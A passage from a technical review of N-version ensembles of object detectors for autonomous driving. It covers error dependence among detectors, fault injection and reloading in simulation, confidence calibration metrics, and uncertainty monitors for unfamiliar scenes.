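Coverage (Cov_OD) is the share of entries that at least one ensemble member got right, and certainty (Cer_OD) is the share that all members got right. In the paper's example, two detectors process a picture of a person, a bike and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bike and neither finds the dog, so the coverage is 2/3 and the certainty is 1/3.

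Adding a member to the ensemble, even a bad one, can never lower Cov_OD. The new member cannot add to the errors that all members share, and any phantoms that only it reports add entries to the list that the others got right. Suppose two detectors miss the same two of ten pedestrians and make no other errors. Coverage is then 0.8. If one of them also reports ten phantoms, the list grows to 20 entries and coverage rises to 0.9, although both detectors still miss the same two people. For similar reasons, an extra member can never raise Cer_OD. The direction of both trends is therefore fixed in advance, so only their size is informative.

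### From one detector to five

Nagao and Machida started with YOLOv8n and added the other detectors one at a time:

| Members | Last one added | Cov_OD | Cer_OD | mAP, affirmative | mAP, consensus | mAP, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YOLOv8n | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 2 | RT-DETR | 0.904 | 0.725 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| 3 | RetinaNet | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
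| 4 | FCOS | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
| 5 | SSD | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

The share of entries that every member got wrong fell from 19.4% with one detector to 4.4% with five. Adding the second detector halved this share, and adding the next three halved it again. If each of the five had been wrong on 19.4% of entries independently of the others, all five would have been wrong together on only about 0.03%.

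The consensus score rises and falls because the rule requires votes from at least half of the members, which means one vote with two members, two with three or four, and three with five. The score fell both times this threshold increased, and rose when a fourth detector was added and the threshold stayed at two. The fifth detector, SSD, was the weakest, with an mAP of 0.427 on its own, which probably also contributed to the final drop.

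RetinaNet, the best single detector, scored 0.588 mAP on its own. This was higher than the consensus (majority vote) of all five detectors and equal to the best affirmative result in the table. Only the consensus of four beat it, by 0.021. Because mAP reflects false detections and the fit of the boxes as well as missed objects, the vote may still have recovered some pedestrians that RetinaNet missed, but Nagao and Machida do not report recall or give separate results for pedestrians and cars.

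### Which detectors share fewest errors

They next added two more YOLO models and tested all 21 pairs and 35 triples that seven detectors allow. The published figures also permit a rough estimate of error dependence. For a pair, 1 − Cov_OD is the share of entries that both members got wrong, and 1 − Cer_OD is the share that at least one got wrong. The two shares add up to the sum of the members' individual error rates. The shared errors divided by the mean error rate then give α, averaged over the two members:

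α ≈ 2(1 − Cov_OD) / ((1 − Cov_OD) + (1 − Cer_OD))

| Pair | Cov_OD | Cer_OD | Estimated α | mAP, affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 0.855 | 0.768 | 0.77 | 0.509 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.77 | 0.496 |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 0.842 | 0.702 | 0.69 | 0.473 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 0.904 | 0.726 | 0.52 | 0.581 |
| RT-DETR and RetinaNet | 0.918 | 0.731 | 0.47 | 0.591 |
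| FCOS and SSD | 0.929 | 0.678 | 0.36 | 0.551 |

The three YOLO models share about three quarters of their errors with one another, and a majority vote of three equal members stops helping once they share half. FCOS and SSD share about a third. Both are convolutional, so an ensemble does not need a transformer for its members to make different mistakes. Of the 21 pairs, 8 share less than half of their errors, and each of these includes FCOS or RT-DETR.

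Nagao and Machida conclude that different architectures give better coverage. Their results mostly support this, but SSD with YOLOv5n has the lowest coverage of all 21 pairs, slightly below the all-YOLO pairs. Different architectures therefore do not guarantee different errors, so a developer has to measure each pair. The α estimates count missed and false detections together. If detectors share fewer false detections than misses, α for missed pedestrians alone would be higher than the values in the table.

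To extend a pair to three members, they recommend adding the detector that has low certainty with both existing members, because its correct detections then differ from theirs. RT-DETR meets this condition for FCOS and SSD, and adding it raised coverage from 0.929 to 0.947, the highest of any triple. Adding YOLOv11n, which agrees with FCOS and SSD more often, raised it to 0.941. The difference is small, and low certainty can also mean that the new detector performs poorly.

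### Why voting falls short of the ceiling

No voting rule can recover a pedestrian that every member missed, so Cov_OD is an upper bound for any voter. Cer_OD is a lower bound for the three rules, because they all keep a detection that every member got right. With five members, the upper bound is 0.956 and the lower bound is 0.628. The members disagree on the third of the entries between these bounds, and to reach the upper bound a voter would have to choose the correct output every time, even when only one member produced it.

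An evaluator can identify that member from the simulator's ground truth, but a voting algorithm in a car has only the boxes and their scores.

The triple with the highest coverage, RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD, scored 0.557 under the consensus rule, less than FCOS alone at 0.570. Their pairwise α values are all below 0.5, but SSD is much weaker than the other two, and a vote among unequal members can overrule the best one. None of the 35 triples beat RetinaNet alone under the consensus rule, where the highest score was 0.571. One triple did under the affirmative rule, with 0.593. Across the triples, coverage had a correlation of 0.72 with the affirmative score and 0.61 with the consensus score, so it is useful for choosing members but predicts the ensemble's score poorly. These correlations are less certain than they would be from 35 separate experiments, because the triples reuse the same seven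 detectors and the same images.

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) compares majority voting with rules that add up the members' class probabilities or give some members more weight. It reports that the weighted rules made a system of three classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0) more robust. Weights help when one member is reliably better than the others, but they help little when only the usually weaker member detects a pedestrian. Nagao and Machida leave weighted boxes fusion for later work.

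### Why extra cameras lowered the score

When Nagao and Machida kept YOLOv8n as the only detector and added the other four camera views, coverage rose from 0.806 to 0.903, but mAP under consensus voting fell from 0.522 to 0.374. It fell to 0.387 under affirmative voting and 0.308 under unanimous voting. On their own, the two side cameras 30 centimetres from the centre scored 0.394 and 0.385, and the two at 60 centimetres scored 0.206 and 0.243.

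The evaluation used the objects in the centre view as the correct answer for all five cameras. Nagao and Machida attribute the drop to objects that appear in a different place, or behind something else, in the images from the side cameras. If the evaluation compares the boxes without correcting for the change of viewpoint, geometry could explain much of the loss. In the image from a camera 30 centimetres to the left, every object is shifted to the right. Relative to the object's width, this shift is the same at any distance, because the shift and the apparent width both shrink as the object moves away.

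For a pedestrian half a metre wide, a shift of 30 centimetres is 60% of the width. The IoU with the correct box is then (1 − 0.6) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.25, so a perfect detection from the side camera counts as both a false detection and a miss. A car 1.8 metres wide shifts by a sixth of its width and has an IoU of 0.71. From the outer cameras, the same car has an IoU of exactly 0.5, the threshold for a match.

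Coverage still rose, because a misplaced box from one camera cannot turn the centre camera's correct detection into a shared error. To use the extra views, the merging software would first have to place all detections on a common map of the road, which requires estimating distance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well five cameras could work together after such a step. In a talk on N-version systems, Machida (2025) favoured giving different models different inputs, based on a numerical example that assumes differences between models and differences between inputs act independently.

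### Different seeds, data and architectures on real images

Simulated streets lack much of the clutter, dirt and odd lighting of real ones, so results from real photographs are an important check. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tested a new kind of detector for people and vehicles on Cityscapes, which has 2,975 training images and 500 validation images of street scenes in German cities. The detector reached an mAP of 49.4% with DeepLabv3+, 51.0% with SegFormer and 55.5% with HRNet, while Faster R-CNN, a much more mature design, scored 59.3%. The choice of architecture affects how well a detector works on real streets, but mAP does not show whether two detectors miss the same people.

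In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured shared errors directly, but on much simpler tasks. They trained classifiers on scanned handwritten characters, small photographs and three-dimensional models of digits. They wanted to know whether redundancy makes safety easier to test. In one of their scenarios, two networks that fail independently would reduce the data needed to demonstrate safety by a factor of about 28,700.

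The researchers made the networks increasingly different by varying first the starting weights and then also the training data and the architecture. Even the errors of the most different networks had a correlation of about 0.60. If two networks have the same error rate p, this correlation gives α = p + 0.6(1 − p), where α is the share of one network's errors that the other also makes. If each network is wrong on 5% of images, α is 0.62, and a majority vote of three such networks would do slightly worse than one of them.

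Gottschalk and colleagues then retrained groups of up to five networks with an added penalty for making errors together. The penalty could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks got worse. Giving each network a different two-dimensional view of the same digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but the benefit was still far from what independence would bring. They describe these experiments as first considerations, and five views of a digit are a weak substitute for camera, radar and lidar data.

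Results on real traffic signs were similar. For a 2025 study of ensembles whose members are periodically reloaded, Wen and colleagues trained AlexNet, LeNet and ResNet50 on photographs of German signs and tested them on 12,630 more. The networks misclassified between 4% and 8% of the signs, and the average α was 0.44. To calculate α for each pair, they divided the number of shared errors by the size of the larger error set, which gives the lowest possible figure.

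The reason why forcing networks apart can backfire appears in a much larger experiment by Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. They trained nearly 600 ensembles of image classifiers, some with an added reward for disagreement among members and some with a penalty for it. An ensemble's prediction was the average of its members' probabilities, and its loss, which is higher the less probability it gives to the correct class, splits into two parts:

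ensemble loss = mean loss of the members − diversity

More diversity therefore helps only if it rises by more than the members' mean loss. Suppose two members each give the correct class a probability of 0.9. The ensemble's loss, the negative logarithm of 0.9, is 0.105, and the diversity is zero. If training lowers one member's probability to 0.5, the diversity rises to 0.042, but the members' mean loss rises to 0.399. The ensemble's loss is now 0.357, more than three times as high. Large networks are confident and right about most images, so they can disagree little more without becoming wrong or less certain. In Abe and colleagues' experiments, rewarding disagreement improved ensembles of small networks but harmed those of larger ones such as ResNet 18. Penalising disagreement often did no harm.

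They also combined 304 separately trained networks into more than 1,000 ensembles, some with one architecture and some with several. Mixing architectures helped slightly, but using more powerful networks helped far more, even though they differ less from one another.

This advice can be right for safety as well as for average performance. Two members that each miss 2% of pedestrians, with an α of 0.4, both miss the same pedestrian 0.8% of the time. If better members miss 1% with an α of 0.6, this falls to 0.6%, despite the greater dependence. But Abe and colleagues measured average performance on classification benchmarks. Rare scenes on which all members fail contribute little to such an average, so a developer still has to count them separately. *AdROD* (2026), which studies ensembles of detectors under deliberate attack, also found that the gains from adding members diminished beyond ten.

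### Driving with damaged detectors

*Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2024) measured how detector errors affect driving by having ensembles control a car in the CARLA simulator. The ensembles combined the small, medium and large versions of YOLOv5. The car followed another vehicle along a single-lane route, and each arrangement drove the route ten times.

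Wen and colleagues created faulty members with PyTorchFI, a tool that alters a network's weights. They used it to put random values between −100 and 300 into a randomly chosen layer, and the damage lasted for the whole run. With three working members, the voter forwarded a detection if two of them gave it the same label and their boxes overlapped with an IoU above 0.8. With two working members, both had to agree. If they did not agree, the voter forwarded nothing and the car kept its current speed and acceleration.

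| Working members | Healthy | Faulty | Runs with a collision | Average frame of first collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 of 30 | none |
| One | 0 | 1 | 27 of 30 | 89 to 119 |
| Two | 2 | 0 | 0 of 10 | none |
| Two | 1 | 1 | 13 of 20 | 64 to 66 |
| Two | 0 | 2 | 9 of 10 | 64 |
| Three | 3 | 0 | 0 of 10 | none |
| Three | 2 | 1 | 0 of 20 | none |
| Three | 1 | 2 | 12 of 20 | 272 to 335 |
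| Three | 0 | 3 | 8 of 10 | 187 |

(Where a row covers several combinations of networks, the table adds up their runs and gives the range of their averages.)

An ensemble of three networks tolerated one faulty member in all 20 runs, but with an ensemble of two, one of them faulty, the car crashed in 13 of 20. These crashes also happened earlier than those with a single faulty detector working alone. The car started each run moving and close behind the other vehicle. When the two networks disagreed, the voter withheld the detection, so the car kept its speed and hit the vehicle from behind. Withholding doubtful detections is therefore dangerous in this setup.

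With two faulty members out of three, the car still crashed in 12 of 20 runs, but much later. The healthy detector can agree with either of two others instead of only one, so agreement is probably more frequent. Wen and colleagues suggest that the delay could give the car time to take evasive action, although their simulated car could not do this.

The experiment cannot show whether an ensemble reduces the ordinary errors of undamaged networks, because every healthy detector completed the route without a collision on its own. The injected faults also favour the voter, because each faulty network had its own random damage, and two networks with unrelated damage seldom produce the same wrong box. But healthy detectors that overlook the same pedestrian agree on a wrong result, and Nagao and Machida's figures show that YOLO models strongly tend to share errors.

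Twenty runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence, even if the runs are independent. Wen and colleagues used one short route on one map, studied only collisions between vehicles, and did not measure the extra computing load.

### Reloading the members

An ensemble of three networks can outvote only one faulty member, so a second fault has to be repaired before it causes harm. In their 2025 study, Wen and colleagues did this by replacing members with clean copies from protected memory, a procedure they call rejuvenation. The software replaces one member at a time on a fixed schedule, whether or not it has detected a fault. It also reloads any member that has stopped responding.

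They tested the procedure with the same three YOLOv5 models on eight routes, two in each of four simulated towns, with five runs per route. A run lasted about 30 seconds. On average, healthy members became faulty after 8 seconds, and faulty ones stopped working after another 16. Reloading took half a second and happened every 3 seconds, with a two-thirds chance of choosing a faulty member first.

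With reloading, the car had no collisions in 40 runs. Without it, the car collided in 33 of 40. On one route, Wen and colleagues also varied the interval:

| Interval between reloads | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0 of 5 |
| 5 seconds | 1 of 5 |
| 7 seconds | 2 of 5 |
| 9 seconds | 3 of 5 |
| No reloading | 4 of 5 |

Five runs per interval are too few to establish a safe interval, but the trend is plausible because a longer wait makes it more likely that a second member fails before the first has recovered. The fault rate in the driving runs was artificially high. For their separate reliability calculations, Wen and colleagues assumed that a member becomes faulty after 1,523 seconds on average, about 190 times longer than in the driving runs, and reloaded one every 300 seconds.

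Reloading a network repairs damage to its memory, whether from a hardware fault or an attacker, but does not correct errors the network learned in training. If the original network misses people in wheelchairs, so does every clean copy. The 40 runs without a collision are therefore evidence about recovery from faults, but they do not show how often undamaged members of the ensemble miss the same person.

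### When two members appear to beat three

The same study contains the result that two members can be more reliable than three. It comes from the reliability calculations, which use the error rates and α of the traffic sign classifiers, and no driving run tested it with reloading. The calculations follow the members as they become faulty, stop working and recover, and average the probability of avoiding a wrong output over time:

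| System | Without scheduled reloading | With scheduled reloading |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Two members | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three members | 0.903 | 0.953 |

Two-member ensembles had higher calculated reliability than three-member ones, both with and without scheduled reloading. This remained true when Wen and colleagues varied the interval and duration of the reloads. Two members score higher because the calculation does not count skipped decisions as errors.

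The driving runs from 2024 cast doubt on this ranking. The two studies used different networks and tasks, so the numbers below are not directly comparable, but the order should be similar:

| Working members | Calculated reliability (signs) | Runs with a collision (driving) |
|---|---|---|
| Two healthy, one faulty | 0.882 | 0 of 20 |
| One healthy, one faulty | 0.944 | 13 of 20 |
| One healthy, two faulty | 0.816 | 12 of 20 |
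| Three faulty | 0.927 | 8 of 10 |

The calculated reliability is higher for one healthy and one faulty member than for two healthy members and one faulty one, but in the simulator the first combination crashed in most runs and the second in none. Part of the difference arises because the calculation treats disagreement between members as harmless, whereas in the simulator it led to rear-end collisions. The calculated reliability is also higher for three faulty members than for two healthy members and one faulty one. This is implausible, because repairing two of three faulty networks should not make the system less reliable, so the formulas for mixed groups probably overstate the errors of three-member systems.

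A two-member ensemble can still be sensible if the car responds safely when the members disagree, for instance by braking gently until they agree again. This would prevent some collisions but cause unnecessary braking, and the amount would depend on how often healthy detectors disagree. In Nagao and Machida's simulated town, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n disagreed on about 9% of entries and FCOS and SSD on about 25%, so FCOS and SSD, the pair that shares the fewest errors, would also interrupt the drive most often.

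## Measurements of confidence and disagreement

A car's software needs a measure of uncertainty if the car is to slow down when detections are uncertain. An ensemble provides two such measures, the confidence score that each member assigns to a bounding box and the spread between the members' outputs for the same object. Developers can check both against labelled images. So far researchers have done this mostly with single detectors and image classifiers, so their results apply only partly to ensembles of detectors.

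### Comparing confidence with outcomes

To test calibration, an evaluator sorts detections into bins by confidence. In each bin, the mean confidence should equal the share of detections that are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of detections in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (detections in bin / all detections) × |share correct − mean confidence|

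Here is a made-up test with 1,000 detections of pedestrians:

| Confidence | Detections | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.040 |

The ECE is 0.075. The detector is overconfident, because the scores in every bin are higher than the share of correct boxes. A small bin with a very large gap would hardly change the ECE. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) therefore also reports the largest gap in any bin and the average gap with all bins weighted equally.

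ECE comes from image classification, where every image has one right answer. In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) adapted it to detectors by replacing accuracy with precision, and called the result detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). On COCO photographs, Faster R-CNN had a D-ECE of 19.2% when a match required an IoU of 0.6, and 32.5% when it required 0.75. Because D-ECE depends on the IoU threshold, a figure reported without the threshold is hard to interpret.

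D-ECE can also group boxes by position and size. In one detector that Küppers and colleagues tested, the error increased towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the kerb often first appears. Correcting the scores by confidence alone does not remove such differences. For another detector, SSD, this correction left an error of 10.7% when boxes were also grouped by width and height, while a correction that accounted for size reduced the error to 4.7%.

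### What a score should mean

D-ECE treats a box that barely reaches the required IoU the same as a perfect one. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, proposed a localisation-aware version, LaECE. It compares the confidence in each bin with the precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. It also averages over classes, so that a common class such as cars cannot hide errors on a rarer one. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, went further and dropped the minimum IoU. In their version, LaECE₀, the ideal score is simply the IoU between the box and the real object. They illustrate the difference with two boxes from a street scene:

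| Measure | Ideal score for a box with IoU 0.74 | Ideal score for a box with IoU 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| D-ECE (minimum IoU 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| LaECE (minimum IoU 0.5) | 0.74 | 0 |
| LaECE₀ | 0.74 | 0.48 |

LaECE₀ preserves more information about the second box, which marks a real object. But it also changes the meaning of the score, so a pedestrian who is plainly there can receive a low score because the box fits loosely, although the decision to brake depends mainly on whether someone is there.

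*Beyond Classification* (2023) averaged the calibration error over several IoU thresholds, as COCO does for average precision. Kuzucu and colleagues object that this can make the target contradictory. A box with an IoU of 0.6 is correct at a threshold of 0.5 and wrong at 0.75. If its score is p, the two errors are 1 − p and p, which add up to 1, so no score is better than any other.

They also criticise the common practice of computing D-ECE only from boxes with scores above 0.30. The detector with the worst D-ECE at that threshold, out of five they compared, had the best at 0.70. Developers should therefore measure calibration at the threshold they intend to use in the car.

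### The pedestrian without a score

A pedestrian whom no member detects has no box and no score, so none of these measures can reflect the miss. In the made-up test above, 695 of the 1,000 boxes are correct. If the images contain 700 pedestrians, the detector finds 99% of them, and if they contain 1,390, it finds half. The ECE is 0.075 in both cases. Küppers and colleagues explain that, for this reason, a developer who sees only the detector's finished output cannot calibrate its scores to recall.

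Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues calibrated, still missed 22.7% of the objects in COCO after calibration, although about 90% of its boxes were correct. They also tested D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, on street scenes from Cityscapes with and without artificial fog. Before calibration, its calibration error was slightly lower in fog, at 18.5% instead of 20.3%, but it detected objects much less accurately. A combined measure of missed objects, false detections and loose boxes rose from 57.2% to 69.4%.

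A detector's probability for background could signal missed objects, but the usual measures exclude it. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that post-processing made Faster R-CNN's background probabilities overconfident and its object probabilities underconfident. For a half-hidden pedestrian, an overconfident background score is the more dangerous error. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) proposes measuring calibration for each real object instead of each detection, which includes missed pedestrians in the calculation.

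*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which deals with tiny people in infrared drone images, again lists the neglect of missed detections among the weaknesses of standard evaluation. It adds that IoU is a poor test of correctness for very small objects. A sideways error of two pixels lowers the IoU to 0.5 for a person six pixels wide, but only to 0.94 for a person 60 pixels wide. The paper regards IoU as stable for cameras on vehicles, although a very distant pedestrian may also be only a few pixels wide.

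### Correcting the scores

Most calibration methods leave the network unchanged and fit a curve that converts its raw scores into corrected ones, using labelled images that the network did not train on. Temperature scaling fits a single number, τ. It raises each class probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With τ = 2, a prediction of 0.9 for pedestrian and 0.1 for background becomes 0.75 and 0.25. Platt scaling fits two numbers, which stretch and shift the scores. Isotonic regression is more flexible. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it picks the curve with the smallest squared error among all curves that never decrease.

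These corrections work well on data similar to the data used to fit them. Küppers and colleagues used an even simpler method, replacing each score with the precision observed in its bin, and reduced the D-ECE of Faster R-CNN from 19.2% to 0.9%. Kuzucu and colleagues applied isotonic regression to 14 detectors and reduced their LaECE₀ from 10.6–34.4% to 6.7–8.9%. Isotonic regression also outperformed several methods that retrain the whole network for calibration.

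A correction curve fitted to one set of images can increase calibration error on another. For D-DETR on COCO, Kuzucu and colleagues measured a D-ECE of 12.8% without correction, 1.3% with a curve fitted to other COCO images, and 14.2% with a curve fitted to a different collection of photographs. On Cityscapes, a curve fitted to clear images reduced LaECE₀ by 11.3 percentage points on other clear images, 8.5 points in artificial fog, and only 5.0 points on images with artificial defects such as blur and noise. A car cannot refit the curve on the road because it has no labels for the images its cameras record.

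Correcting a single detector's confidence scores with a curve that never decreases changes the scores but cannot rank a real pedestrian's box above a false detection that scored higher. A developer could compensate for the uncorrected scores by moving the threshold instead. Correction helps more in an ensemble, where each member has its own curve, because it can change which member's box is kept when the boxes are merged.

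### Calibrating detectors before merging them

When non-maximum suppression merges the boxes, a detector that gives high scores to everything displaces the other detectors' boxes, whether or not its own are better. Oksuz, Kuzucu and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *MOCAE* with three convolutional detectors, RS R-CNN, ATSS and PAA, on COCO. RS R-CNN was slightly less accurate than the other two but gave much higher scores, and it supplied 96.5% of the boxes in the merged output.

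They then used isotonic regression to calibrate each detector's scores to the IoU of its boxes. Five hundred labelled images were enough to fit the curves. After calibration, each detector supplied between 26% and 40% of the merged boxes.

| System | mAP | Objects found at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector (PAA) | 43.2 | 83.4% |
| Three detectors, raw scores | 43.4 | 83.6% |
| Three detectors, calibrated scores | 44.7 | 85.1% |

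Calibration accounts for nearly all of the gain. Calibrated merging cut the share of missed objects from the best detector's 16.6% to 14.9%, a reduction of about a tenth. These figures are based on up to 100 boxes per image, many with scores too low for a car to act on, and on everyday photographs instead of traffic scenes. With a more elaborate merging method, the calibrated ensemble reached 45.5 mAP, while deep ensembles of five copies of one detector scored between 44.5 and 45.0. Oksuz, Kuzucu and colleagues attribute the difference to detectors of the same type making similar errors, which agrees with the overlaps that Nagao and Machida counted among YOLO models.

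*Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (2026) also identifies miscalibration as an obstacle to combining complete detectors. It studies a learned gate that sets how much weight each detector receives. Such a gate could give more weight at night to a detector trained on night scenes, but the developer would then have to test the gate for errors too.

### Why an average can be too cautious

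Averaging the members' scores can also make the merged score too low, even if every member is perfectly calibrated. Suppose that a candidate region contains a pedestrian half the time, so the prior odds are even. Two calibrated members each output either 0.8 or 0.2. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If both members output 0.8 and their evidence is independent, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94, whereas averaging gives 0.8.

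If the two members rely on the same evidence, the second score adds nothing, and 0.8 is right. The correct combined probability therefore depends on how much evidence the members share, but averaging gives the same answer regardless.

With independent evidence, both members output 0.8 in 34% of cases and 0.2 in another 34%. In the remaining 32%, one outputs 0.8 and the other 0.2, and the average of 0.5 is correct. When they agree, the average is off by 0.14. The ensemble therefore has an ECE of about 0.10, even though each member's is zero. The correct probability also depends on the prior. If only one region in ten contains a pedestrian, two independent scores of 0.8 imply a probability of 0.993, because each score already reflects evidence strong enough to outweigh the low prior.

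Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, proved a general version of this for two-class problems. They define a score that is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For two members with equal weight, averaging lowers the score:

score of the average = mean score of the members − ½ × mean of (p₁ − p₂)²

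Here p₁ and p₂ are the members' probabilities for the same input. If both members are calibrated, the average of p₁ and p₂ is underconfident unless the two are always equal, and the underconfidence grows with the difference between them. This is a problem for N-version systems, because their developers make the members different on purpose.

Averaging can lower confidence, which can be useful because many networks are overconfident. When Rahaman and Thiery averaged the predictions of 30 separately trained image classifiers, the ensemble was consistently less confident than its members. This improved calibration if the members were overconfident and worsened it if they were already calibrated or underconfident. They found that mixup, a common training method that blends pairs of images and their labels, tends to produce underconfident networks.

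Their remedy is to average the members' predictions and then fit one temperature to the average. With small training sets, this could halve the ECE compared with an ordinary deep ensemble. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that this method works about as well as fitting a shared temperature for all members based on the ensemble's performance. The important step seems to be fitting the temperature to the whole ensemble's output.

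This is consistent with the detector experiments. Members of a deep ensemble already score boxes on the same scale, while RS R-CNN and ATSS do not and need calibration before their scores can be compared fairly. A developer with mixed detectors can calibrate each one, merge the boxes and then calibrate the merged scores. The last step is especially necessary with weighted boxes fusion. In the earlier example, this method gave a score of 0.50 to a pedestrian whom two of three networks had found, but its formula does not ensure that half of the boxes with that score are correct.

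### Disagreement as a difference of entropies

An average hides how far apart the members are. To measure that, researchers often use entropy, which is zero when a prediction puts all its probability on one class and largest when it spreads the probability evenly. For class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Disagreement is then the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. It can never be negative, because averaging predictions cannot reduce entropy below the members' mean, a property that Rahaman and Thiery also use to explain why ensembles are less confident. The table gives probabilities in the order pedestrian, car, background:

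| Member A | Member B | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0, 0.2) | (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the average prediction is evenly split between pedestrian and background. In the first row, the two members are certain of opposite answers, so one of them must be wrong. In the third, both are undecided, perhaps because the person is almost hidden and the image has too little information. More training or another network might settle the first case but would probably not help much in the third. The car should still respond similarly in both cases, since there may well be a pedestrian ahead. Software that slowed the car only when the members disagreed would not slow it in the third case, so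 it should also check the entropy of the average.

The outputs in the fourth row are correct if the road is empty. If a pedestrian is there, both members are wrong with high confidence, and their outputs are the same as they would be for an empty road.

Other measures of spread share this limitation. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) trains five classifiers from different random seeds and adds up the variance of their probabilities for each class. This sum is also zero whenever all five assign the same probabilities, even if their prediction is wrong.

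Disagreement is harder to measure in detectors because the software has to match the members' boxes before it can compare probabilities. If one member has a box where another has none, the software can treat the missing box as certain background or retrieve the low scores that the second member discarded. Treating it as certain background exaggerates the disagreement if, for example, the second member gave a pedestrian a score of 0.45 and the threshold was 0.5. If no member has a box, the software has no probabilities to compare.

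### How many errors disagreement reveals

A second network can serve as a check on the main detector. When the main detector is wrong about an object, the second network reveals the error only if it is right, which has probability 1 − α, where α is the error dependence. α therefore limits the benefit of disagreement as a warning, as well as the benefit of voting.

The α estimated from Nagao and Machida's simulated town was about 0.77 for YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, so disagreement between them would reveal only about 23% of one detector's errors. For FCOS and SSD, α was 0.36, so disagreement would reveal about 64%. If the two networks have equal error rates, the main detector is right in half of their disagreements, so half of the warnings would be false alarms.

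Disagreement is even less useful as a warning in hard scenes. In the earlier example of easy and hard frames, the members were unanimous in three quarters of the vote's failures on hard frames, so disagreement would have flagged only the remaining quarter.

An ensemble's high confidence does not rule out an error, because members trained on the same street scenes may all be overconfident about the same unfamiliar object. In a test with small training sets, Rahaman and Thiery found that image classifiers became more overconfident as the test images became less similar to the training images. Abe and colleagues found that more powerful networks differ less from one another, so using better members may not make disagreement a more sensitive warning of errors.

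Dropout sampling produces several predictions with less computation than training several networks. The software runs one network repeatedly, switching off a different random selection of its internal units each time, and measures how much the predictions vary. All runs use the same trained weights, so they are likely to share more errors than separately trained networks would. As with deep ensembles, averaging the predictions does not guarantee good calibration. When Rahaman and Thiery averaged 20 dropout models trained with mixup, ECE rose from 6.6% to 7.6% on one set of small images and from 4.9% to 9.1% on another.

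Developers can also train a second model, called a "meta classifier", to predict whether each detection is correct. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* studies these models and compares dropout with a measure based on the network's gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust weights. A meta classifier can expose false detections, but it can't flag a missed pedestrian because the detector has drawn no box for it to assess.

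### Recognising unfamiliar scenes

Some monitors assess the whole image instead. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania tested whether single detectors can recognise unfamiliar images from their own scores. For each image, they averaged 1 − confidence over the three most confident detections. In the driving experiment, they took detectors trained on one set of road images and tested them on 45,000 road images from another set and 110,000 images that contained none of the objects the detectors look for.

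The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. Faster R-CNN reached an AUROC of 97.3% and ATSS 97.6%. Four detectors trained on everyday photographs scored between 94.1% and 94.8% overall, but only about 84% to 86% on the unfamiliar images most similar to the familiar ones. The scores depended heavily on how the uncertainties of the individual boxes were combined. Adding up the uncertainties of all boxes in the driving test gave Faster R-CNN 27.1%, far worse than guessing.

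A monitor with an AUROC of 97.3% could still raise frequent false alarms in use. If the scores of ordinary and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor that catches 95% of unfamiliar images would also flag about 14% of ordinary ones. At ten frames a second, it would average more than one false alarm every second, unless the software waits for several alarms in a row. With an AUROC of 84%, a monitor that catches the same share of unfamiliar images would flag about 60% of ordinary ones.

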